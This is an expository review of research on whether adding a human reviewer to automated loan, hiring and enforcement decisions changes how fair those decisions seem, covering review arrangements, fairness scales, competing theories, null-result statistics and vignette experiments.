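# How Human Review Affects the Perceived Fairness of Automated Decisions

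## Forms of human review and how perceived fairness is measured

Human review of an automated decision means that a person examines, approves or can overturn a result that a computer system has produced. Banks, employers, universities and public agencies use such systems to grant loans, screen job applications and allocate places or benefits, and many of them include a person somewhere in the process. They do so partly to improve accuracy and partly in the hope that the people affected will find the decision fairer. Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a decision or the process behind it to be, and researchers study it with questionnaires and experiments. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* that a system may meet a formal statistical criterion of fairness, such as demographic parity (roughly, equal rates of favourable decisions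 across groups), and still seem unjust to the people subject to its decisions.

### One loan application, five arrangements

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment about a fictional loan applicant called Kim. Kim enters an income, credit score, employment status and requested amount in a bank's online form and receives a rejection by email a few hours later. Who at the bank read the form varies between the experimental conditions.

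In the oldest form of human review, a person decides alone. A loan officer, for example, reads the file and approves or rejects the loan without seeing an automated score. The officer sees every case before the bank decides and can change the result until the bank emails its decision.

In an AI-advised human decision, the officer still reads every file and makes every decision, but a system has already attached a score or recommendation. The officer formally keeps full authority, but how much they keep in practice depends on how heavily they rely on it.

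In a human-supervised automated decision, the system decides and a person monitors it, stepping in for some or all cases. In the version that Yurrita and colleagues described to their participants, the system evaluates every request, and a bank employee reviews only those where the system's confidence in its prediction is low. The employee can change the result in those cases before the applicant learns of it.

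A bank may also fully automate the decision and offer human review on appeal, so nobody sees Kim's file until Kim objects to a rejection. Yurrita and colleagues described two kinds of appeal. Kim could send more information for the same system to evaluate, or could ask a person to make a new decision from the information already on file. Only the second kind guarantees that a person reads the file, and that person sees only the files of applicants who object.

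Finally, a decision can be fully automated. People designed the system and may watch its approval rates, but no one reads Kim's file or can change the result.

The distinction between automated advice and automated decisions matters in European data protection law. The Article 29 Working Party, then an independent EU advisory body, illustrated it with a loan example while drafting its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The passage, as reproduced in Privacy International's *submission on profiling guidance* (2017), contrasts a human who decides on the loan using an automatically produced profile with an algorithm whose decision goes straight to the applicant.

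Engineers tend to use different terms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines a human in the loop as someone who approves each decision, a human on the loop as someone who monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop as someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Kim would find it hard to tell a human over the loop from no human at all. The terms are also used loosely. Yurrita and colleagues call their low-confidence check a human-in-the-loop design, although the employee is on the loop by this taxonomy. It is therefore safer to rely on what researchers told their participants than on the label.

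Real systems also mix these arrangements. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked American job seekers about hiring systems, including one in which an AI screens applicants first and a human decides among those who pass. Applicants who fail the screen get a fully automated rejection.

### Token and substantive review

Human review also varies in what the reviewer does. In token review, a person is formally present but rarely examines the case or changes the result. In substantive review, a person examines the case and has the competence, time and authority to change the result. Regulators make much the same distinction. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), calls for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who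 considers all the relevant data. A person who routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result does not count. The ICO, the British regulator, applies similar conditions to reviewers built into the process and to those who step in after an automated decision.

Review under any of these arrangements can therefore be token or substantive. An officer who has four hundred AI-scored files to clear by Friday and presses "confirm" on each gives token review, even though the officer formally makes every decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes case-by-case approval as typically decaying into rubber-stamping under pressure of volume. An appeal reviewer who phones Kim's employer about a misread payslip gives substantive review, even though the original decision was fully automated. The rate at which reviewers overturn the system is an imperfect measure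 of how substantive their review is, since a careful reviewer of an accurate system will mostly agree with it.

Kim sees none of this. The email may mention a member of staff, but Kim cannot tell from it whether that person spent twenty minutes on the file or two seconds. Participants in experiments are often in the same position, because they have to imagine the reviewer from a sentence or two of description.

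### What the studies measure

The simplest way to measure perceived fairness is with a single question, where respondents read about a decision and rate how fair it was on a five-point or seven-point scale. In *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 39 empirical studies and counted seven that used single items and 16 that adapted existing fairness scales. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues examined 43 studies that Starke and colleagues had identified and counted 19 with single items and 15 with reused or adapted instruments. The counts differ, but neither team found a fully validated scale for the perceived fairness of automated decisions.

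A single fairness rating lets people weigh things as they like, but researchers can't see what they weighed. Organisational psychologists separate distributive fairness (the outcome), procedural fairness (the process), informational fairness (the explanation) and interpersonal fairness (the treatment a person receives). Adding a reviewer most directly changes the process, so if it affects perceived fairness at all, the effect should appear in ratings of procedural fairness.

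Researchers usually measure perceived fairness with a 2001 scale by the organisational psychologist Jason Colquitt, which includes seven items on how far a procedure followed certain rules. Yurrita and colleagues used these items with some rewording, scored each from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree) and averaged the scores. The invented scores below show how one respondent might rate Kim's rejection with and without a bank employee supervising the system.

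| Item | What the respondent judges | Fully automated | Human-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Could Kim express a view? | −2 | −2 |
| Influence | Could Kim affect the outcome? | −2 | −2 |
| Consistency | Does the bank treat all applicants alike? | 2 | 1 |
| Lack of bias | Is the process free of prejudice? | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy | Does the decision rest on sound information? | 0 | 1 |
| Correctability | Can someone put a mistake right? | −2 | −1 |
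| Ethicality | Does the process meet moral standards? | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.43 | −0.43 |

Adding an employee may raise a respondent's ratings of accuracy and correctability, because doubtful files get a second look, but lower the ratings of consistency and lack of bias, because two applicants with the same figures may now meet different people. If these changes cancel out, a researcher who reported only the average would conclude that supervision made no difference to this respondent. Yurrita and colleagues noticed slightly lower scores for consistency and lack of bias under human oversight, though in an exploratory analysis that they had not planned in advance.

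Still, there are reasons to be cautious about single items. Testing seven of them separately makes a chance finding more likely. Respondents also may not distinguish between the different kinds of fairness. When Tolsdorf and colleagues adapted an organisational fairness scale to AI chatbots and piloted it on 122 Americans, the scale failed to separate its dimensions, as if people were giving one overall judgement several times. Loan decisions may differ, but this would need to be tested.

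Colquitt has pointed to another weakness in his scale, which runs from "to a very small extent" to "to a very large extent". In *Adding the "In" to Justice*, Colquitt, Long and colleagues (2015) observe that it measures only how far a procedure kept to the rules, not how far it broke them. This is a problem for research on token review, because a bank that offers no way to reply and a bank that invites a reply but discards it unread could both get the lowest score for voice.

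Some researchers build their own scales. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, averaged six items about a hiring process, including whether it was fair to job-seekers, whether it was fair to the employer, whether it would lead to great hiring decisions and whether it would make mistakes. Answers to the six items were closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.91). But fairness to an applicant is still different from good hiring, and a reviewer could raise such a score just by seeming competent.

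Researchers often measure other reactions alongside fairness. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, treat trust as a judgement of the decision-maker's ability, integrity and benevolence. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that people should accept its decisions. Acceptance is the willingness to go along with a decision or a system. Wang and colleagues had job seekers choose between two hiring systems and then rate how acceptable each was. Researchers measure blame when a decision has gone wrong, by asking participants how much of the fault lies with the reviewer, the organisation or the system's developer.

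These reactions can differ. Kim may accept that the bank has the right to set its lending rules and still find this rejection unfair, or may put up with a fully automated decision because it came quickly. Lindermayr and colleagues expect fairness judgements to be one of several influences on acceptance, and think acceptance may also affect fairness judgements. Which system people would choose is therefore weak evidence of which system they think is fair.

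### Whose perception

*The future of artificial intelligence at work* (Langer and Landers, 2021) distinguishes decision-makers from the "second parties" whom a decision targets and the "third parties" who observe its effects.

By that standard, many participants in this literature are onlookers, even when the researchers are interested in decision subjects. Yurrita and colleagues asked people about Kim's rejection rather than their own, because people tend to rate a process as fairer when it has favoured them. But a reader with nothing at stake may not want what a rejected applicant wants. Wang and colleagues came closer by recruiting people who were looking for work and asking which system they would prefer to face, although the answers did not affect anyone's application. Esch and colleagues worked with students who were actually being assigned topics for their university courses, and told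 some of them that a lecturer had made the allocation and others that an AI had.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studied operators, the people who use AI to make decisions. Its 48 participants decided whether to grant parole, with and without an AI recommendation. The experiment measured the fairness of their decisions, so it doesn't show how a prisoner would feel about having parole decided this way.

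### Experimental designs

Random assignment lets experimenters draw causal conclusions. If chance determines whether a participant reads about a supervised or an unsupervised system, the two groups differ on average only in what they read, so a gap in ratings too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the description. A vignette experiment therefore measures the effect of describing a reviewer, which may differ from the effect of an actual reviewer.

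In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one version. Yurrita and colleagues crossed two levels of explanation, two of oversight, three of appeal and two of stakes, which made 24 versions for 267 people. Each version had only about eleven participants, but the test of oversight compares everyone who read about a supervised system with everyone who did not.

In a within-subjects design, each participant goes through every condition. In the parole experiment, the same people decided unaided, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation about fairness. The researchers balanced the order across participants so that practice would not favour one condition. This design needs fewer participants because each person serves as their own comparison. In studies of perceived fairness, however, someone who reads about a system with a reviewer straight after one without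 can guess what the researcher is testing, and the contrast may produce a preference that an applicant who meets only one system would never form. Conjoint experiments also create this contrast, since respondents see two systems side by side. Wang and colleagues showed each respondent eight such pairs.

Researchers running field experiments often cannot randomise participants individually. Esch and colleagues assigned 39 whole courses to their four conditions. Students in the same course share a lecturer and an experience of the allocation, so the 329 students provide less information than 329 assigned individually would.

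### When a null result is evidence of no effect

Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when a gap at least as large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if there were no true effect. A nonsignificant result is only an absence of evidence for a difference, so *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* calls it a fundamental misinterpretation to conclude from one that the reviewer did not matter.

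Suppose a small study finds that a reviewer raises perceived procedural fairness by 0.2 points on the scale from −3 to 3, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.6. The result is not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to a gain of more than half a point, which a bank might pay for. If a much larger study finds a rise of 0.02, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.12, that result is not significant either, but the interval excludes any sizable effect.

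An equivalence test provides a rule for making this distinction. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) explains that the researcher first sets the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.3 points in either direction. One test then checks whether the data rule out an effect of −0.3 or lower, and another checks whether they rule out 0.3 or higher. Passing both at the 5% level is equivalent to having the whole 90% interval inside the bounds, so the large study passes and the small one fails. The result depends on the bounds chosen. Wang and colleagues studied whether features such as a right of appeal matter more to applicants when a hiring system makes more mistakes. They preregistered a change of up to 0.05 in a feature's effect on the probability of choosing a system as negligible, and they checked how narrower and wider bounds would alter the conclusions.

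The Bayes factor takes a different route. *BF*₀₁ is the probability of the data if there is no effect, divided by their probability if there is one:

*BF*₀₁ = Pr(data | no effect) ÷ Pr(data | effect)

*Replication of null results* explains how to read the Bayes factor *BF*₀₁: values above one favour no effect, values below one favour an effect, and values near one are inconclusive. Multiplying the factor by the prior odds of no effect gives the new odds. Yurrita and colleagues report a *BF*₀₁ of 7.43 for human oversight, so someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the probability of no effect at about 88%. They call this moderate evidence, which seems right, since it is much stronger than a nonsignificant result alone but well short of proof.

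Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, prefers Bayes factors because they use the data to show whether a study was sensitive enough to distinguish two theories. The researcher must specify what effects the alternative hypothesis predicts, and predicting implausibly large ones makes the evidence for the null hypothesis look stronger than it is. Bayes factors can also be used to decide when to stop collecting data. Esch and colleagues continued until the Bayes factor for each main outcome reached at least 3 in favor of either the alternative or the null hypothesis, which took four semesters.

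## Why a human reviewer might make a decision seem fairer

Psychologists developed most of the relevant theories by studying courtrooms and workplaces, decades before banks automated their lending. They disagreed about what makes a procedure fair, so their theories give different reasons why a reviewer might make Kim's loan rejection seem fairer. Applying the older theories to human review of automated decisions requires some inference.

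### Control over the outcome

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker studied how people want their disputes settled. According to *Organizational Justice*, a later review of the field, they argued in 1975 that disputants see a procedure as fair when they have process control, meaning they can voice their concerns to try to influence the outcome. Decision control, by contrast, is the power to settle the dispute. A litigant leaves decision control to the judge but can keep a good deal of process control by choosing which evidence the judge hears.

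Thibaut and Walker's group compared the two kinds of control. In *Procedure*, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976) gave 128 students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and 128 in Hamburg an assault case to resolve, with a five-dollar prize for the winning side. The students considered 12 procedures, ranging from a decision-maker with total control to private bargaining between the parties. In both cities they preferred procedures that gave more opportunity to present evidence. The Chapel Hill students generally wanted a third party to settle the case, but the Hamburg students did not. Students tended to rate procedures as fairer when the third party had less control over the decision and the parties could present more evidence.

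A bank employee who rereads Kim's form gives Kim neither kind of control, because the bank still has the final word and Kim has had no further chance to speak. Yurrita and colleagues described two kinds of appeal. In one, the applicant sends more information to the same system, which would give Kim some process control. In the other, a human makes a new decision from the old file, which would give Kim none. If control is what people want, the appeal to the system should seem fairer. A human reviewer does give Kim some control when Kim can tell the reviewer a fact that might change the result, and this should matter more to Kim if the system is often wrong.

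A loan rejection also differs from the disputes in these experiments. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) noted that procedural justice research had focused on third parties who intervene in a dispute and had left two-party procedures largely unexplored. Kim's only opponent is the bank, which employs the reviewer.

### Correcting mistakes

Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980 that people judge a procedure by whether it follows certain rules. *Organizational Justice* lists consistency, bias suppression, accuracy, correctability and ethicality among them. Correctability most clearly explains why a human reviewer might make a decision seem fairer, because the reviewer may catch a misread payslip before the lender refuses an applicant's loan.

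It also implies that a reviewer is worth more when the system makes more mistakes. Suppose a system wrongly rejects a share *e* of qualified applicants. A reviewer who checks every case reverses a share *c* of those mistakes, but also wrongly rejects a share *h* of the qualified applicants whom the system had approved. The net gain for qualified applicants is

*G* = *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *h*

If the reviewer catches half the mistakes (*c* = 0.5) and wrongly reverses one correct approval in twenty (*h* = 0.05), then at an error rate of 30%, review prevents a net 11.5 wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants. At an error rate of 10%, the net figure is 0.5, and below about 9%, review causes more wrongful rejections than it prevents. A reviewer who sees only appeals from rejected applicants has no correct approvals to reverse, so the second term is zero. A token reviewer changes no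 decisions, so the gain is zero.

These invented figures describe actual performance, but perceived fairness would depend on what Kim believes about that performance. On this theory, someone who thinks the system hardly ever errs has little reason to want a reviewer, even if the system errs often. A second algorithm that caught the same mistakes would satisfy the rule just as well as a human reviewer would.

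Wang and colleagues call this the error-correction account, and they tested it in a hiring experiment. They consider its prediction clearest for a right of appeal, because a rejected applicant can use an appeal directly to get a decision reversed. Involving a person from the start also allows errors to be corrected, but applicants might value it for other reasons, such as the authority of whoever decides.

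### Standing

People may value a voice in a decision for more than the chance to influence the outcome. *Decision control and process control effect procedural fairness* describes an experiment that placed 119 undergraduates in apparent conflict with other participants. It varied how much influence the students had over the content of the hearing and whether the decision was binding. Students with more influence over the hearing judged the procedure fairer whether or not the decision was binding. If they wanted a voice only to influence the outcome, they should have cared less about it when they were free to reject the decision. Wang and colleagues cite later research in which a voice raised fairness judgements even when it came too late to change the decision, which is harder still to explain by a wish for control.

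The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed that people also look for signs in a procedure of how an authority regards them. Lind and colleagues describe relational factors that include status recognition and neutrality, which is the belief that a decision rests on a full, open and accurate assessment of the facts. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) distinguish how authorities reach decisions from how they treat people, and note that people may learn about their standing in the group from both. They suggest that people may not feel treated with human dignity when a computer handles their case as a mere data point, although people may also see the computer as neutral.

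A reviewer could therefore make a decision seem fairer even without correcting an error. If a bank employee reads Kim's file and writes back that the rejection stands, Kim still gains some evidence of having been worth the employee's time. The benefit should depend on whether a person visibly attended to the case rather than on the error rate, so supervision that skips most files would do little for the applicants whose files nobody opened. A person's relationship with the organization may also matter. Tyler and Steven Blader argued that respectful treatment counts most for people who identify strongly with a group, which suggests that a reviewer would do more for an employee seeking promotion than for an online lender's customer.

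Token review is also more likely to work under this account than under the others, because respect is easier to display than to verify. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword", and that description fits token review. A bank could seem fairer by paying someone to listen politely and change nothing. But an applicant who found out that the reviewer had never opened the file would have clear evidence of disrespect, and might judge the bank more harshly than if it had never promised a reviewer.

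### Being treated as an individual

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) argue in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* that people see algorithms as reductionistic. In their account, people first assume that an algorithm turns a person's qualities into numbers and drops whatever it can't count (quantification). People then conclude that it can't consider the remaining facts in relation to one another (decontextualisation). Both beliefs make the decision seem less fair because it appears to rest on incomplete information. These beliefs may be wrong about a particular system.

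In the first experiment, 199 online workers read that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff, and that either managers or an algorithm had chosen which employees. On a seven-point scale, the managers' decisions averaged 4.92 for fairness and the algorithm's 4.21, a difference of half a standard deviation. Participants thought that the managers and the algorithm gave similar weight to quantities such as hours worked, but that the algorithm gave less weight to leadership, attitude and potential. They also estimated that the algorithm considered more factors (about seven) than the managers did (about six), so perceived thoroughness does not explain why the managers seemed fairer.

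The researchers then asked 1,654 employees at a large private university to rate the fairness of a possible new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. An HR team or an HR algorithm would make the decisions, using either quantitative factors, such as project completion rates, or qualitative ones, such as leadership skills. The algorithm scored 3.35 for fairness and the team 3.52. Quantitative factors scored 3.30 and qualitative ones 3.58. The two effects were additive, so employees also rated the HR team as less fair when it used only quantitative factors. Both differences were small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation, among employees who had some reason to think the change might affect them.

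The third experiment comes closest to human review. It asked 189 online workers about a company's annual bonuses under four arrangements:

- an algorithm decided alone;
- an algorithm decided and the HR team could then adjust its figures by up to 10%;
- the HR team decided and had the option of considering an algorithm's recommendations;
- the HR team decided alone.

Participants rated the two processes led by an algorithm nearly half a standard deviation less fair than the two led by people. Newman and colleagues conclude that people saw the adjustable algorithm much as they saw the algorithm alone. Earlier research had found that people who use algorithms for forecasting accept them more readily when they can adjust the output slightly, but the employees whose bonuses are at stake can't adjust it themselves.

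The conclusion about adjustment is weaker than the one about who leads. Each version had about 47 readers, and the main test pooled the versions in pairs. The researchers did not report an equivalence test between the adjustable algorithm and the algorithm alone, so the adjustment could still have a modest benefit. The 10% limit is also severe. It suits an HR team that can trim a bonus, but a reviewer who could overturn Kim's rejection would have far more authority.

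Two experiments with students tested whether secrecy about the process explained the results. In the first, 197 students read a detailed account of a performance review in which employees could put their sales figures in context in a short video. The students still rated an algorithm as less fair than a manager (3.87 against 4.35), although both would assess the same video. In the second, 213 students prepared for a recorded interview that they believed could put them on a shortlist for jobs. (The researchers cancelled the recordings at the last minute.) A human evaluator seemed fairer than an algorithm when the students received details of what the evaluator would assess, but not clearly fairer when they received little detail. So mentioning a human reviewer may not be enough to make a decision seem fairer, at least when people have something at stake and don't know what the reviewer will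 assess.

On this theory, a reviewer makes a decision seem fairer by considering what the system left out. To do this, the reviewer needs real discretion and should preferably make the decision, so token review should not make it seem any fairer. The effect of the system's error rate is less clear. A very accurate system might persuade people that it misses little of importance, but someone may still feel that it missed what was unusual about them.

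Newman and colleagues acknowledge that the theory overlaps with the standing account, because refusing someone a promotion without considering all the relevant facts will probably feel disrespectful. They think missing information is the likelier explanation in most of their studies, because in all but the university experiment the participants were unlikely to feel a strong tie to the organisation they were rating. However, they did not measure respect, so they can't rule out the standing account. In the studies that traced the effect through beliefs about missing information, the same people rated both the information and the fairness, so someone who disliked the algorithm could have marked it down on both.

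### Someone to answer for the decision

People make mistakes and have prejudices, but others can demand reasons for their decisions. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) make this point in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* and warn that algorithmic systems, which in their basic form do not give reasons, threaten this accountability. They cite earlier research on human decisions to link reasons to fairness. A thorough explanation helps people judge whether a procedure was just, and people who think it was are more likely to think the outcome just too.

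A reviewer gives Kim someone to ask about the decision, but this helps only if the reviewer can explain it. A loan officer who made the decision can say that the debts looked too high for the income. An employee who supervised an opaque system may be able to say only that it gave Kim a low score, so token review would stop seeming fair once Kim asked for an explanation.

Automated systems can also give reasons. Binns and colleagues studied automated explanations, such as a list showing how much each piece of information counted for or against an applicant. If people want a reviewer mainly for the reasons, a good automated explanation should partly reduce their need for one. It would still not give them someone to hold responsible. A reviewer who fills that role may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little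 control over.

### Why review might make a decision seem less fair

Leventhal's rules also give reasons why a reviewer might make a decision seem less fair. A computer applies the same criteria to every applicant, while a person may be tired, like one applicant's employer or distrust another's surname. If people value consistency and freedom from bias, letting a reviewer alter the system's decisions brings back the inconsistency and bias that automation appeared to remove. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) also lists acting without self-interest among Leventhal's criteria, and a reviewer employed by the bank is not fully disinterested.

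Newman and colleagues set out this possibility before arguing against it. They cite research in which removing bias was especially important for fairness in formal, business-like settings, and a study in which employees found appraisals fairer after their employer suppressed bias, even though their own ratings fell. A bank's lending process is also highly formal and business-like.

People who expect a human reviewer to be prejudiced have good reason to prefer an automated decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review several studies in which people rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones. Students in a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues thought an algorithm would make university admissions fairer and less biased than a committee would. Araujo and colleagues found that people judged automated decisions as fairer when the consequences were severe. In an experiment by Miller and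 Keiser, black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local police employed few black officers.

The type of task also seems to matter. In a study by Nagtegaal, public employees thought human decisions were fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and fully automated decisions were fairer for simple tasks. This fits both sides of the argument, since individual judgement adds most to decisions that numbers capture poorly. Lending could count as either kind of task, depending on whether people think of it as arithmetic or as a judgement of character.

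Most of these studies compare a person with a machine, but a reviewer works alongside one. The more a reviewer can change, the more bias they should seem to add. A token reviewer can introduce almost no favouritism, a supervisor who checks only doubtful cases can introduce a little, and an officer who decides every case can introduce the most. This ranks the three by fairness in the opposite order to the individual-treatment theory, so the two effects may offset each other in an average. People also know that algorithms can be biased, and those who suspect bias in the one being used might welcome a reviewer as a check.

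### What each theory predicts

The theories are compatible, and nearly all of them predict that a decision will seem fairer if a careful reviewer listens to Kim, fixes an error and explains the result. An experiment that finds this effect therefore can't show which theory explains it. Experiments that vary the error rate, the reviewer's effort or the reviewer's authority separately are more informative. The table assumes that people know what the reviewer does. If they know only that a person is involved, they may mistake token review for substantive review, and token review could then produce any of the benefits.

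| Theory | Does the effect grow with the error rate? | Is token review enough? | Does it matter whether the person decides or supervises? | Could review backfire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes, because influence is worth more when a wrong decision is likelier | No | Only if it changes how much the applicant can influence | Yes, if it takes away a chance to be heard |
| Correctability | Yes | No | Only if one arrangement catches more mistakes | Yes, if the reviewer spoils more decisions than they repair |
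| Standing | No | Possibly, if it still shows some respect | Yes, if a supervisor never opens the file | Yes, if the attention turns out to be a pretence |
| Individual treatment | Unclear; high accuracy may ease the worry about missing information | No | Yes, the person should decide | Unlikely |
| Accountability | Not directly | No, once someone asks for reasons | Yes, a person who decides can give their own reasons | Yes, if the reviewer cannot explain the result or merely absorbs the blame |
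| Inconsistency and bias | No, the harm depends on the reviewer's discretion | It brings no benefit but does the least harm | Yes, deciding does more harm than supervising | Yes, this is the main prediction |

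## Vignette experiments that add a human to an automated decision

Far more vignette experiments compare human decisions with automated ones than add a human to an automated decision. The comparisons still give a rough idea of how much a human might contribute to perceived fairness, though their results conflict.

### A person instead of a machine

In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) asked 179 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge forecasts of whether ten loan applicants would repay. Some read that a credit analyst had made the forecasts, and others that a statistical model had. The forecasts were equally accurate in both cases. Four of the ten were wrong, each giving a poor chance of repayment to someone who had repaid. Participants learned the true outcome after each forecast.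 By the end, they rated the model about a third of a standard deviation less fair than the analyst, and were about half a standard deviation less keen for their own bank to use it.

Participants rated the model and the analyst much the same until the first mistake. In one version of the experiment, the four errors fell on two men and two women, and in the other they all fell on women. The first error lowered the model's fairness rating more than the analyst's when all the errors fell on women, but the difference was not significant when they fell on both sexes. Two participants who had seen the analyst wrongly mark down creditworthy women, but no men, still described the analyst as fair in their comments.

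Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, in *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, found the reverse. They told 196 people, many of them students, that either an automated system or a human had refused someone a loan. Both groups received the same explanation: the applicant's details, a ranking of the factors that counted, and three changes that would each have led to approval. On a five-point scale of informational fairness, the automated system scored 3.68 and the human 3.47, a difference of again about a third of a standard deviation. Ratings of trustworthiness did not clearly differ.

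The machine's advantage was significant among participants who knew more than the median about AI but not among the rest. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that knowledge of AI changes the effect, but they tested the two halves separately, and a significant result in only one half doesn't establish that the halves differ.

These two experiments conflict less than they first appear to. Schoeffer and colleagues' participants never learned whether the applicant would have repaid, so they could not see the decision-maker make a mistake, and Mok and colleagues found no gap before the first mistake. The questions also differed. Informational fairness concerns the explanation, and a ranked list of factors with exact thresholds may sound more natural coming from a computer than from a loan officer. If people turn against a machine because they see it make mistakes, a reviewer should matter most to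 people who have seen it fail. The experiments that add a person to an automated decision have hardly tested this, since at most they describe error rates and don't show participants a particular error.

### Two experiments that found no clear benefit

The experiment in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* also took place on Mechanical Turk. The researchers told workers that the platform was trying out an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. The workers read about the algorithm, answered quiz questions about it, gave their worker ID and learned that they had passed or failed. The result was random, but the researchers did not explain this until the end, so the participants, unusually for this literature, had reason to think that the decision was about them.

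Half of the 579 participants read that the algorithm made the final decision. The others read that the platform's staff then considered the algorithm's decision case by case. Adding staff review raised the fairness rating by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale (standard error 0.113, 95% confidence interval about −0.13 to 0.31). Failing lowered the rating by 1.04 points, and reading that the algorithm made more mistakes for some demographic groups lowered it by 0.40.

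This is stronger evidence against a benefit than most nonsignificant results. The 90% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.28, so the result would pass an equivalence test with bounds of ±0.3 points. A company is therefore unlikely to gain half a point by adding a sentence about its staff.

But the manipulation was a single sentence among descriptions of who had built the algorithm, how it worked and how much the company disclosed. The researchers suspect that it was weak and that participants may not have believed it. The sentence also didn't specify whether the staff could overrule the algorithm, so some readers might imagine that the staff made a real second decision and others that they simply approved the algorithm's.

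If people value staff for correcting mistakes, adding staff should improve ratings more when the algorithm is biased. The experiment's estimate is 0.17 points in that direction, but with a standard error of 0.22 it is inconclusive. The effect of adding staff was also 0.42 points lower among people who failed than among people who passed, a difference that just misses statistical significance. The researchers examined ten such interactions, so this one may well be due to chance. If it is real, it is a problem for anyone who adds a reviewer to console rejected applicants.

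In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, the human had a smaller role. A bank employee saw only the low-confidence cases, but made "the final verdict" on those. Adding the employee barely changed the average rating of procedural fairness (*F* = 0.004, *p* = 0.95). Offering Kim an appeal strongly affected the same ratings, so the questionnaire could detect a difference.

Readers did not learn whether Kim's application was one of the doubtful ones. Those who assumed it was not had no reason to think that a human had seen the file, so they were in effect reading about a fully automated rejection. Half of the readers did have a clue, an explanation that Kim would have got the loan by asking for 5% less, and one participant thought that a human would have overlooked such a small difference. It would be useful to know whether the supervisor had more effect on these readers, but that was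 not among the eleven hypotheses that Yurrita and colleagues planned to test.

The slight fall in the consistency and lack-of-bias scores is also doubtful, because Yurrita and colleagues report that oversight had no effect on any of the seven items individually.

At the end, participants could write what would have made the process fairer, and these open answers are more informative. Of the 267 participants, 75 wanted more human involvement, including some who had read about a supervisor and some who had not. Thirteen thought a human should make the final decision in every case, and one of them specifically objected to reviewing only the low-confidence applications. Another 47 comments were requests for a chance to discuss the case with a person.

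Other participants saw advantages in the machine. Forty-seven mentioned its speed, 44 said it treats everyone alike, and 39 said it removes human prejudice. One wrote, "It's fair because it can't be biased because it's AI." Asking people what would improve a process invites them to request additions, so the 75 requests do not prove that a supervisor would have raised anyone's rating. But they suggest that the average may hide a disagreement between participants who would welcome a supervisor and those who would rather not have one.

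### Mixed and positive results

Nagtegaal's study of simple and complex tasks among public employees also included decisions that a human and an algorithm made together. According to the summary in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), the combination could raise ratings of procedural fairness for simple tasks. For complex tasks, employees favoured it over a human alone when they judged the two side by side, but not when each employee judged only one arrangement.

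The side-by-side result is less relevant to Kim, who experiences only one procedure. The baseline was also a human decision, so the result shows how employees feel when a manager starts using an algorithm. Adding human review to an automated decision could have a different effect.

The clearest positive result comes from the 2025 work, which began with interviews. Amsterdam had designed but not used a system to rank reports of illegal holiday lets so that its inspectors would know which to investigate first. The researchers discussed this system with 21 people in Europe and North America who rented out their own homes to tourists and might one day be flagged by such a system.

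Nineteen of the 21 landlords judged the decision-maker's ability by how much civil servants took part. Most were glad to have software sift the reports, and eight expected officials to correct its errors. One of the eight, thinking of out-of-date licence records, said, "There has to be someone checking." Six thought an AI could not take account of context or let an owner argue back. The landlords mostly thought about human involvement at the moment of decision, and only three showed much interest in what people had done earlier, when building the system.

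The researchers then ran an experiment with 223 people, who were not selected for experience of renting out property. In the fully automated version, an AI assessed a reported address, and its verdict determined whether the owner received a warning letter. In the other version, the AI only screened the reports, and a civil servant evaluated its output and used their own judgement to decide whether to send the letter. The experiment also varied whether the AI applied rules or calculated a probability, and whether it used public records or camera footage.

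Involving a civil servant made a large difference to ratings of the decision-maker. It accounted for about 32% of the variation in ratings of ability (an eta squared of 0.32, or roughly 1.4 standard deviations), 24% for integrity and 18% for benevolence. Benevolence ratings still stayed below the midpoint of the scale from −3 to 3, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without. Fairness, rated on a single seven-point question, was 1.25 points higher when the civil servant decided.

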